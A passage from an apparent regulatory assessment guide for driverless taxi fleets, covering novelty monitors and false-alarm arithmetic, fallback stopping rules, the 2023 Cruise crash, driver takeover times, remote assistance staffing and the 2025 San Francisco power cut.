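Some would say that an assessor should not ask why a taxi brakes, because a car's behaviour is what injures people. On this view, a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers is safer regardless of how its software works. Understanding the software also guarantees little, since Uber's engineers knew their own design rules and still missed the danger. Nolte, Salem and colleagues add that much of the uncertainty comes from the open world the cars drive in, and would remain if the software contained no AI.

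This view is right about a service that keeps running the same software in the same conditions. With enough miles, the assessor can measure the harm without a theory of its causes. But those miles don't exist at the time of approval, and each new city or software version weakens the earlier evidence. An average also gives almost no weight to situations that have not yet occurred. If all 1,000 taxis rely on the same shortcut, they may all fail when the coincidence it depends on ends, such as when the city replaces its bus stop signs.

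Under the definition used here, a system understands something if its behaviour stays right when irrelevant features change, which is an outcome testers can observe. Someone who cares only about outcomes should therefore welcome controlled changes and held-out families, because they measure outcomes in situations that ordinary driving rarely produces. The remaining disagreement is over probes and written reasons. An assessor can side with the outcomes view on these and use them mainly to decide which behaviour to test next.

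### The comparison with the human driving test

Human drivers get a licence after a short test. In Britain, the practical part takes about 40 minutes, and the examiner doesn't check whether the candidate would stop for a horse, a collapsed road or a person pushing a bicycle. It may seem unfair to demand more from an automated taxi that has driven 20 million miles.

A driving test can be short because the candidate is a person who, by 17, has spent years among moving objects and other people. The examiner assumes that somebody who can cope with a roundabout also recognises a child in a costume, knows that water can be deep and wonders why a stranger is waving both arms. Long experience with other people supports this assumption, so the test only has to sample what is specific to driving, such as controlling the car and following the rules.

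In terms of conservative Bayesian inference, the examiner starts with high prior confidence in the driver, and a 40-minute test adds a little to it. That confidence can be misplaced, as the high crash rate of new drivers shows. People also take shortcuts and invent reasons for what they did. But their mistakes are mostly familiar, and one driver's odd habit doesn't spread to a thousand cars overnight.

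The same presumption does not apply to an automated driving system. It may handle a roundabout better than any human test candidate and still lose track of a pedestrian it keeps reclassifying, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Authorities might one day justify a shorter test for a particular kind of design if records from many systems of that kind showed that success in certain tests reliably predicts success on the road.

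Developers may reply that models trained on huge amounts of text and video now have general knowledge of the world, much as a 17-year-old does. They have a point, since such a model could probably explain why a resident might be waving at traffic. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that a model can answer a question about a scene correctly and still plan an unsafe path through it, so the assessor would have to see the taxi slow down.

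## Recognising the unfamiliar on the road and falling back safely

A taxi that slows down for the waving resident only has to detect that something is unusual and drive in a way that would reduce harm if there were danger. It doesn't have to work out that the street is about to collapse. This is less demanding than handling every situation, but it requires a monitor that detects unfamiliar situations and a fallback that leaves people safer than if the taxi had driven on.

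### How a vehicle can notice that something is wrong

The simplest monitor checks whether conditions are within the limits of the ODD, such as the limit on rain. Engineers can test it easily by feeding in values on either side of a limit. It fails if the measurement is wrong or if the ODD doesn't list the danger, as with the undermined street.

Disagreement between sensors or between driving models is another warning sign. If the laser scanner detects something solid on the road while the camera software reports empty asphalt, one of them is wrong, and the taxi can slow down without first determining which. Engineers can also train five copies of a driving model with different random numbers and compare the paths they plan. The paths nearly coincide in familiar traffic but tend to scatter in a strange scene. However, copies trained on the same recordings can have the same weakness and plan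 the same wrong path. Sensors can also all be wrong together, since camera, laser and radar would all report an intact road above the washed-out ground.

A monitor can also measure how far a scene lies from the training data. The driving model turns each camera image into a long list of internal numbers, z. Engineers fit a statistical description to the lists from the training set, and in service the monitor computes a novelty score,

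−log p(z),

where p(z) is the density of training scenes around the current one. Ordinary streets get low scores. The method needs no list of hazards, but it reacts to anything rare, including a harmless new advertisement. It can also miss what matters. A model that never learned to use gestures may produce almost the same numbers for someone hailing a taxi and someone warning of a collapse.

Prediction error is the difference between what the system predicted a moment ago and what its sensors measure now. If it predicted that a cyclist would ride on at 5 m/s and the cyclist is lying on the road a second later, the error is about five metres, and the taxi's other predictions about the scene may be unreliable too. Prediction error works well for detecting sudden events, but only after they happen, and the ground under the street produces no error until it gives way. Small errors are also common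 in traffic, so engineers can't set the threshold very low.

A monitor may gain some time by looking ahead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a monitor that predicts an autonomous ship's next state and checks whether that state would be unlike the training data. But the prediction is probably least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. In the survey, novelty detection is only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the flow of data, and the model's delays and outputs. Monitors should also notice gradual shifts, according to the survey. If electric scooters replace half of a city's bicycles over a year, the training data will no longer represent the traffic well, even if no single scooter sets off an alarm.

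### What current monitors achieve

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors on two research models. Its main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad frame higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

The first model draws a map of the lanes from camera images. A frame counted as bad if the lanes the model had matched to real ones were off by more than half a metre on average.

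| Monitor | AUROC | Frames flagged | Mean error, flagged frames | Mean error, other frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | 0.729 | 16% | 0.66 m | 0.47 m |
| Trained on the model's internal numbers | 0.780 | 32% | 0.64 m | 0.44 m |
| Trained on the model's output only | 0.825 | 33% | 0.65 m | 0.43 m |

This was the best of the novelty scores. A cruder one, computed from averages over all the cameras, had an AUROC of 0.636 and flagged half of all frames. The flagged frames were worse than the rest, so the monitors have some ability to detect bad frames. But bad frames were common, and about a third of the remaining frames were bad even after the output monitor had removed the fifth it rated riskiest.

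The second model plans a path directly from the cameras, and was counted as failing when that path was on average more than 2 m from the recorded one. A monitor trained on the model's internal numbers scored 0.868. A monitor given only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal numbers brought no statistically clear gain. The planned path also determines the error, which could have favoured the second monitor. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for failures that depend on other things, such as contact with the road boundary, and again found no clear gain. This is mildly good news for assessors, because if other models resemble these two, an outside team could build a useful monitor without access to the manufacturer's model.

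These monitors predict a model's errors, which is slightly different from detecting unfamiliar situations. In earlier work on trajectory prediction that Advani and colleagues cite, novelty scores detected new scenarios, while trained monitors were better at predicting errors. A trained monitor is trained on past failures, so its training probably helps least with new kinds of failure.

### Six hundred false alarms a day

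Suppose the example applicant's 1,000 taxis are each in service for ten hours a day, counting waits at the kerb. That makes 600,000 one-minute segments. The test record suggested about 50 unusual events a day, and some last longer than a minute, so say that 60 segments contain something unfamiliar. A monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 60 = 57
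- false alarms: 0.001 × 599,940 ≈ 600

Only 57 of the 657 alarms, or about 9%, are for unfamiliar segments, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of ordinary segments correctly. It also misses three unfamiliar segments a day. The fleet should meet situations of an entirely new type about four times a week. If the taxis needed to stop only for those, roughly one alarm in a thousand would be justified.

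The published monitors fall far short of this standard. If the scores of good and bad segments follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.924 catches only about 14% of the bad segments at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. To catch 95%, it would have to flag about 35% of ordinary driving, or 210,000 segments a day. The monitor in the example needs an AUROC above 0.999.

If each false alarm stops a taxi in its lane for two minutes, the fleet blocks lanes for a total of 20 hours a day. Each taxi stops for no reason about four times a week. If a tenth of these stops fall in the busiest hour, a taxi stops somewhere in the city every minute during that hour, and each stop makes the drivers behind brake or swerve.

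The applicant can trade missed situations against false alarms by moving the threshold:

| Threshold | Share caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 48 | 60 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 57 | 600 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 59.4 | 6,000 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 60 false alarms for each extra situation caught, and moving from the middle one to the low one adds 2,250. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the taxi does when the alarm sounds. Suppose that driving on through an unfamiliar segment hurts someone once in 1,000 times, and that a needless stop hurts someone once in 200,000. If stopping prevents all of the harm from driving on, up to 200 needless stops are acceptable for each extra catch, so stopping is justified at the middle threshold but not at the low one. If a needless slowdown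 hurts someone once in ten million times and slowing prevents only half of the harm, the limit rises to 5,000, so slowing down is justified even at the low threshold. A sensible design would therefore slow down on weak evidence that a segment is unfamiliar and stop only on stronger evidence.

If two monitors had to agree before the taxi stopped, and they erred independently, they would together catch 90% of the unfamiliar segments and raise less than one false alarm a day. But low sun or a dirty lens can cause both to err at once. If one false alarm in ten has such a shared cause, 60 a day remain.

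An assessor can check the false-alarm rate far more easily than the share of unfamiliar situations the monitor catches. The 20 million test miles contain about 64 million minutes of driving, almost all of it ordinary, so the applicant can replay the recordings through the monitor and count the false alarms. Unfamiliar examples are scarce, so the share caught is harder to estimate. If the monitor flags 57 of the 60 types that occurred only once in the test record, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 86% to 99%. Even that estimate means little if the developers tuned the monitor on those same events.

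### From the alarm to a standstill

An alarm is one of several triggers for a fallback. The British paper of September 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists leaving the ODD, collisions, faults, a remote command to end automated driving, and a person's failure to take over.

Suppose a taxi at 80 km/h detects a sagging cable ahead that it can't classify. It first slows down, which gives it more time to classify the cable. If it still can't, it selects a stopping place that it can reach with the systems that still work, checks that the way there is clear, and drives there. It then applies the parking brake, switches on the hazard lights, and informs the passengers and the control centre. The taxi is now in a mitigated risk condition and should stay there until the cause has gone or somebody has dealt with it.

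| Stopping place | Further driving from 80 km/h | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | About 60 m, 6 seconds | Brakes and steering | Traffic from behind |
| On the shoulder | About 200 m, 15 seconds | Also detection to the side and rear | Cyclists or parked cars on the shoulder |
| Car park 600 m away | 600 m, about 70 seconds | Almost the whole system | Driving on with a possible fault |

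Stopping in the lane is the easiest fallback for the taxi, but it demands the most of other road users. If the taxi stops just after a bend, a driver behind at 80 km/h may have only 50 m to react. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², that driver hits the taxi at about 58 km/h. To stop before the bend instead, the taxi would only have needed to decide earlier.

The best place to stop depends on the trigger. If heavy rain has exceeded the ODD limit but the sensors still work, driving slowly to the car park is probably safest. If the front sensors have failed, driving the 600 m there without them is worse than stopping in the lane. Some places, such as a railway crossing, are wrong whatever the trigger. In the undermined street, a taxi that pulls over promptly may park on the part that is about to collapse.

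### What the rules say about stopping

The UN rules of June 2026 specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how or where, according to guidance proposed for UNECE. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. The guidance gives stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as examples, without ranking them. In April, SAE International proposed adding that every system, with or without a fallback user, must aim for a safe location after leaving its operational design domain and obey traffic rules on the way there, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

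China's GB 44721 is more specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 system whose fallback user doesn't respond must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must let the fallback user intervene, and nobody can reactivate it until the vehicle is restarted. A Level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. Both must switch on the hazard lights. Existing vehicle types have until July 2028 to comply.

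The Chinese order of preference gives an assessor something definite to test, but it bases the choice of fallback mainly on how badly the vehicle has failed. It is less suited to a taxi that has no fault but can't interpret the scene in front of it. The UN approach can cover that case, but only if the applicant has worked out a good rule and the assessor insists on seeing it.

In autumn 2026, UN experts left open several questions about stopping. One, raised in the British paper, is how to define a mitigated risk condition and assess its risk. Canada wants the rules to require the system to select such a condition as well as try to reach it. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with a European road-safety group, propose that a system with a fallback user should go straight to a fallback if there is too little time to hand control to that user.

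The largest gap concerns unsafe stopping places. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in April that the UN text does not require a report under "failure to achieve" a minimal risk condition if a vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place or causes conflicts on the way. In July the experts removed the passage on the choice of stopping place from their draft guidance and postponed the question of what to do if that place contributes to a collision while the vehicle is still stopped there. Stopping a taxi just after a bend could therefore count as a successful fallback. The group responsible for the next phase first meets on 7 December and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, so for now the assessor has to set a standard for stopping places case by case.

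### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A fallback caused some of the worst harm in a well-known robotaxi crash. It involved an empty taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, at night in San Francisco. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from their reports:

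| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead against the signal |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | A human-driven car hits her |
| −0.8 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead of it |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
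| 1.8 | It stops, and about a twentieth of a second later sets off to pull over |
| 3.8 | The wheel spins because her trapped body resists the movement |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip makes the taxi slow to a stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The reports leave open whether the taxi could have anticipated the first impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman points out that, according to the same Exponent report, the taxi's predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision almost five seconds before the impact, but the software did not account for that possibility. Exponent also calculated that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided contact.

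The second movement is harder to defend because the taxi pulled over with a person underneath it. Pulling over clears the road after a minor side impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. Exponent also acknowledged that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

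The dragging ended because of a check that had nothing to do with pedestrians. It detected that the wheels were not moving the car as they should, and the taxi slowed down without diagnosing why. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. This very simple use of prediction error worked, but four seconds too late. The taxi had earlier clues of the same sort, since it had lost track of the pedestrian a few feet away just after a car hit her.

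The commissioned reports warrant some caution because Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes, and Koopman found Exponent's report heavily redacted in places. The regulators' records support the central facts. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash, according to Cruise's own statement. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the company's description of the defect, which NHTSA quotes, the collision detection system could make a car pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was.

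### Testing the fallback as behaviour

Koopman argues that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. He would accept a brief wait for remote assistance even if the vehicle blocks the road. He also suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis encouraged designs that clear the lane quickly. If so, anger over needless stops affected how a vehicle responded to a real emergency.

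The draft of the UN's global technical regulation went beyond a brief wait and called for "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group. The Alliance objects that this seems to assume help will be close by, while response times vary widely. Guidance proposed for UNECE partly addresses this by recognising an exception for vehicles that somebody must move before anyone can verify that the system still works. The Alliance's objection has some force for a car stopped in a fast lane an hour from the nearest police station, but it does not apply to the first few seconds after a stop, and the Cruise taxi waited only a twentieth of a second.

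An applicant may argue that its fallback handles whatever its other evidence doesn't cover, but the fallback needs evidence of its own. At 657 alarms a day, the fleet would perform about 240,000 fallbacks a year if it stopped for each one. Suppose the same monitor ran during the whole test programme and triggered 64,000 fallbacks, and the safety drivers let the car complete every one without harm. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of harmful fallbacks could still be as high as 1 in 21,000, or about 11 a year.

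Nearly all of those 64,000 fallbacks would also have followed false alarms, so they would show how the taxi stops in ordinary traffic, but the assessor needs to know how it stops when something is wrong. Testers can check this on a track. They can put a dummy under the car after a staged collision, and the taxi should stay still. They can place a cyclist on the shoulder, and the taxi should not pull onto it. They can also give the software the wrong impact type to see whether one wrong diagnosis is enough to make the taxi move.

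## Assessing human oversight in the vehicle and from a distance

When a driverless taxi stops because it can't interpret a scene, somebody still has to decide when it may move again. An applicant may go further and claim that a person will handle whatever the software can't. How credible that claim is depends on where the person is, what they can see and how many seconds they have to act.

### Who can help, and how fast

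| Role | What the person does | Time to act in an unseen situation |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver | Watches the road throughout and takes over unprompted | A second or two |
| Fallback user | Takes over when the system asks | About 10 seconds |
| Remote assistant | Answers a question or suggests a path while the ADS drives | Seconds if somebody is free, much longer in a queue |
| Remote driver | Steers and brakes over a data link | Usually none until the vehicle has slowed or stopped |

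A UK paper for the UN drafting group's October 2026 session, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divides remote roles into four categories. In remote termination, a person disables the ADS until the order is withdrawn. In remote fleet management, a person observes vehicles without driving them. In remote assistance, a person supplies information while the ADS continues driving. In remote driving, a person performs the driving task from a distance.

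The last two can be hard to tell apart. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff can only give advice. Tesla, answering the same inquiry, said that its staff may drive a robotaxi as a last resort, taking control at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo said it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. It had used the tool only in training. An assessor should classify such tools by who chooses the vehicle's movement, whatever the applicant calls them.

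Of the people who oversee an automated vehicle, test drivers have the best view but the least time to react. They also have to stay alert while nothing happens, which the Uber operator in Tempe failed to do. Even looking at the road may not be enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable system on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to react to a bag or a car in the lane. Twenty-one of them crashed while looking at the object, despite instructions about the system's limits, apparently because they expected the car to respond.

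The example applicant's taxis will have neither test drivers nor fallback users once the service is running. Fallback users matter when assessing a Level 3 application, because the whole safety argument may depend on them.

### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation No. 157 sets out how a Level 3 lane-keeping system hands control back to the driver. The system first has to check that the driver is available, from signs such as eye blinks and deliberate movements. When it reaches a limit, it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning and add one the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver takes control, the system switches off. If not, it may begin stopping the vehicle, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began, unless there is a severe failure.

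At 130 km/h a car travels 361 m in 10 seconds. The system can give a fallback user 10 seconds to take over before the end of a motorway, because it knows from its map where the motorway ends. If the sensors detect a fallen load 150 m ahead, the car reaches it in 4.2 seconds, so the system must handle the load itself. A fallback user therefore doesn't help in the most sudden situations that the tests did not cover.

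The average driver seems quick enough to take over when there is time. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster if they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment, but a driver on an ordinary commute has not had that practice.

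Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was 4.6 seconds for people with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for people who were reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. They had no need to hurry, but a system that began to stop the vehicle after 10 seconds would have done so before they took control.

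Drivers who take back control quickly do not necessarily drive well. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave simulator drivers who were busy with a tablet either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided faster but handled the situation worse. In a later experiment with 72 drivers, Gold, Körber and colleagues (2016) varied the traffic between none and 20 vehicles per kilometre. With other vehicles present, drivers took longer to respond, came closer to a collision and crashed more often. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again, during which a car at 130 km/h travels well over a kilometre.

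These are simulator results, and the participants knew something was likely to happen. More importantly, the hazards were easy to recognise once a driver looked up, but in the undermined street, someone who looks up has only a few seconds to work out why a resident is waving.

### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rare and difficult ones. But operators keep their skill only by using it, and automation removes the easy daily work that gave them practice. The person who takes over therefore needs more skill than before but is likely to have less. Bainbridge added that people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens, even when highly motivated.

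The argument applies closely to the fallback user but less well to remote assistants. Because they work for a whole fleet, an assistant may see more unusual situations in a week than a private driver sees in years. If each of the applicant's 1,000 taxis needs help five times in its ten-hour day, the control centre answers 5,000 requests a day, and a handful of people share the roughly 50 unusual events a day.

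As the software improves, remote assistants receive a different mix of requests. In 2022 about 90% of remote interactions at Motional, another American developer, concerned unusual static obstacles, such as something blocking a lane. The share is now about 6%, because its cars can get round most of these obstacles themselves. An applicant that measured its assistants' speed and accuracy on the old mix would have to measure them again, since the remaining requests may well be harder.

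### The handover proposals of October 2026

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council brought a set of amendments on handover to the October session. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they would change the procedure as follows:

- The warning would use light plus sound or vibration, continue until the handover ends, and grow stronger if the user doesn't respond in the expected time.
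- The vehicle would suspend any films or games that it offers only while the system is driving. An advance notice telling the user to get ready would not count as the start of the handover.
- A user would count as ready only if physically able to reach the controls, looking at the relevant parts of the scene (which may be several), and having already responded appropriately.
- The system would give up control gradually and could take it back if the vehicle was becoming unsafe.
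- If the user still wasn't ready when the time ran out, the system would end the handover and bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition.

The gradual transfer addresses the unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues measured, and the readiness test would catch a driver who grabs the wheel without looking up. But the amendments can't give a driver more time than the situation allows, so the five sponsors also want the system to skip the handover when time is too short. Until the UN group decides on the proposal, an assessor can use the list as questions for the manufacturer.

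### What a remote assistant can see and answer

Transmission delay attracts the most attention. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that draws on replies from seven companies, lists average delays of up to 300 milliseconds and cites research suggesting that a delay of that length can make remote driving dangerous. In 300 milliseconds, a vehicle travels 6.7 m at 80 km/h but only 1.3 m at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, which is a good reason for such a limit.

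In remote assistance, the person adds much more delay than the network. Waymo's average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". In five seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 7.5 m, about two lanes, so a path that was clear when the assistant approved it may be blocked when the taxi sets off. The companies all say their vehicles recheck the scene and reject unsafe advice.

That safeguard can fail. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also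 passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

An automated car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way. It has much less basis for rejecting a human's answer when it requested that answer because its own assessment was uncertain. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped, and the human's answer made its behaviour worse.

Assistants also see only what the vehicle sends them. If spray covers a camera, the assistant gets the same blurred picture as the software. The wording of the question also limits what they notice. In the undermined street, an assistant asked "is the lane clear?" will probably answer yes, but one asked "is anything unusual here?" might notice the resident. Sound would help too. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its staff can hear what its vehicles pick up.

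Finally, the connection can fail. Motional's cars then come to a controlled stop, and Waymo's can keep driving to find a place to pull over. In either case, safety depends on the vehicle's own fallback.

### Staffing a fleet of 1,000 taxis

Suppose each of the applicant's taxis makes one request every two hours and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. The average number of assistants at work is

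1,000 × 30 / 7,200 ≈ 4.2.

Four assistants could not keep up, because requests would arrive faster than they could answer them. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying handling times, gives an average wait of 22 seconds with five assistants, 5 seconds with six and about half a second with eight. Eight assistants for 1,000 taxis therefore looks generous.

Now suppose that something happens across the city that makes each taxi need help after every five minutes of driving. Handling the requests would take 1,000 × 30 / 300 = 100 people. Eight assistants can answer 16 requests a minute, so each taxi would get an answer about once every 62 minutes. It would drive for five of those minutes and stand still for the other 57. Almost 600 taxis would be waiting within five minutes of the start, and the number would level off at about 920.

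More staff would be of limited help. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for just over 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. At that ratio, the applicant would have 23 assistants, and each taxi would still stand for about 17 of every 22 minutes. An applicant could call in reserves, but they would have to arrive within minutes. It would do better to prevent the requests or to let the taxis proceed safely without an answer. It could also take taxis off the road before the queue forms. Zoox says it reduces the number of robotaxis available when its assistants are stretched.

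### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire caused a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left Waymo cars stuck at dark traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to cross such junctions by themselves, but in some cases a car first requested confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced this check as a precaution during its early deployment.

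The most detailed account is Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first five hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Cars waiting for an answer stood at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

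The nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer came from these 829 cars. Some reports misreported the figure as 1,500 stranded cars, nearly twice as many as were there. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as at dark signals. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

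The vehicles could evidently handle most of the junctions. A safety measure that made each car wait for a person failed once hundreds of cars needed the same people. Two months later, Waymo told the senator that the software usually resolves its question before an assistant answers, which is true of requests that let the car continue. The assessor needs to know which requests do so and which hold the car in place.

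The delays also affected emergency services. A city dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Stalled cars also blocked one another. Smith points out that such a jam may have to be cleared in a particular order, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately.

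Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a region as having no power. At the hearing covered in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a Waymo manager said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This should prevent the same queue, but it also removes the human check from junctions where the company once thought it necessary. The safety case for those junctions now depends on the software alone. The 7,000 crossings are decent evidence that the software can cope, although assistants had confirmed some of them.

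However, the repair is narrow. An earthquake would bring rubble, leaking gas and people in the road, and the cars would send requests for help with all of them at once. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so demand for help may peak as the connection fails. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the fleet would handle an earthquake properly.

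California obtained less than that. In May the commission's staff asked Waymo for its procedures for operational disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, its measures to limit the disruption and its messages to riders, and the staff approved its expansion in August. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the staff could judge only whether the passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars might block its trolley tracks, but the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road.

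### Evidence to require

No company in the Markey inquiry would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help. An approval authority is in a stronger position than a senator, because it can refuse the application. It should ask the example applicant for at least the following:

| Evidence | Too weak | Strong enough to use |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | One average for the fleet | Rates by type, weather and district, with requests that hold the taxi in place listed separately |
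| Response time | Average on a normal day | The slowest 1% in a drill where hundreds of taxis ask at once |
| Assistants' errors | Training records | Results on planted questions with known answers, including misleading ones |
| No answer | A statement that the taxi stays safe | Tests with the link cut at junctions, on fast roads and across the whole fleet |
| Emergency line | A telephone number | Unannounced calls during the drill |

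The applicant can run the drill mostly in simulation, with real assistants answering requests from simulated taxis. At least one cause of those requests should be kept from the assistants beforehand, since a crew that handles a rehearsed problem well, such as dark traffic lights, may not handle an unfamiliar one. A California law already provides a benchmark for the emergency line by requiring companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

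Checking how often remote assistants give wrong answers takes a large sample. If they answer 5,000 requests a day and get one in 1,000 wrong, the fleet receives five wrong answers daily. By the 3/n rule, they would have to answer about 3,000 planted questions without a mistake to show that their error rate is no higher than one in 1,000. The assessor should also have engineers deliberately send the taxi wrong answers and count how many it acts on.

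Audits of procedure are useful but don't replace these tests. In 2025, before the power cut that December, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited training and daily operations in Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that they followed the industry's best practice.

The UK's October paper suggests possible new requirements for how an ADS performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Consumer Reports wants incident reports to state the miles driven, whether the system asked somebody to take over, and whether remote staff were involved.

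### Whether people close the gap

There is a good case for human support, because people understand what a waving resident means and a vehicle that has stopped somewhere safe can wait for a person to look. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) expect that even mature systems will need human help with failures and with situations outside their operational design domain (ODD).

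A remote assistant can prevent harm in an unseen situation only if the taxi detects that it needs help, the danger develops slowly enough, an assistant is free, and the answer is right. Suppose the taxis detect 95% of such situations, 70% of those leave time to stop and ask, and assistants answer 98% of the requests correctly and promptly. Assistants would then resolve about 65% of the roughly 220 encounters a year with new types of situation, or about 143. The software would have to handle the other 77 without help.

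Raising the assistants' accuracy from 98% to 100% would help with only three more encounters a year. The applicant could help with about 20 more by making the taxis slow down earlier, if that raises the share of encounters that leave the assistants enough time from 70% to 80%. The calculation assumes that the encounters are spread over the year. If 200 of them come in one afternoon, the assistants will reach only a few in time.

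An assessor can give credit for remote assistance if an automated taxi is already safe while it waits, since the assistant then mainly gets the passengers moving again. If the taxi is safe only when somebody answers, the assessor should treat the situation as one the system can't handle, because the applicant is relying on a person the taxi may not be able to reach.

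## Auditing the safety case and running the authority's own tests

The example applicant has made claims about how often its taxis will meet something new, how well they will notice it, and how safely they will stop. It has to combine these claims in a safety case, a single argument that the taxis are acceptably safe. The assessor can look for flaws in that argument and test the taxis in situations the applicant didn't choose.

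### How a safety case is built

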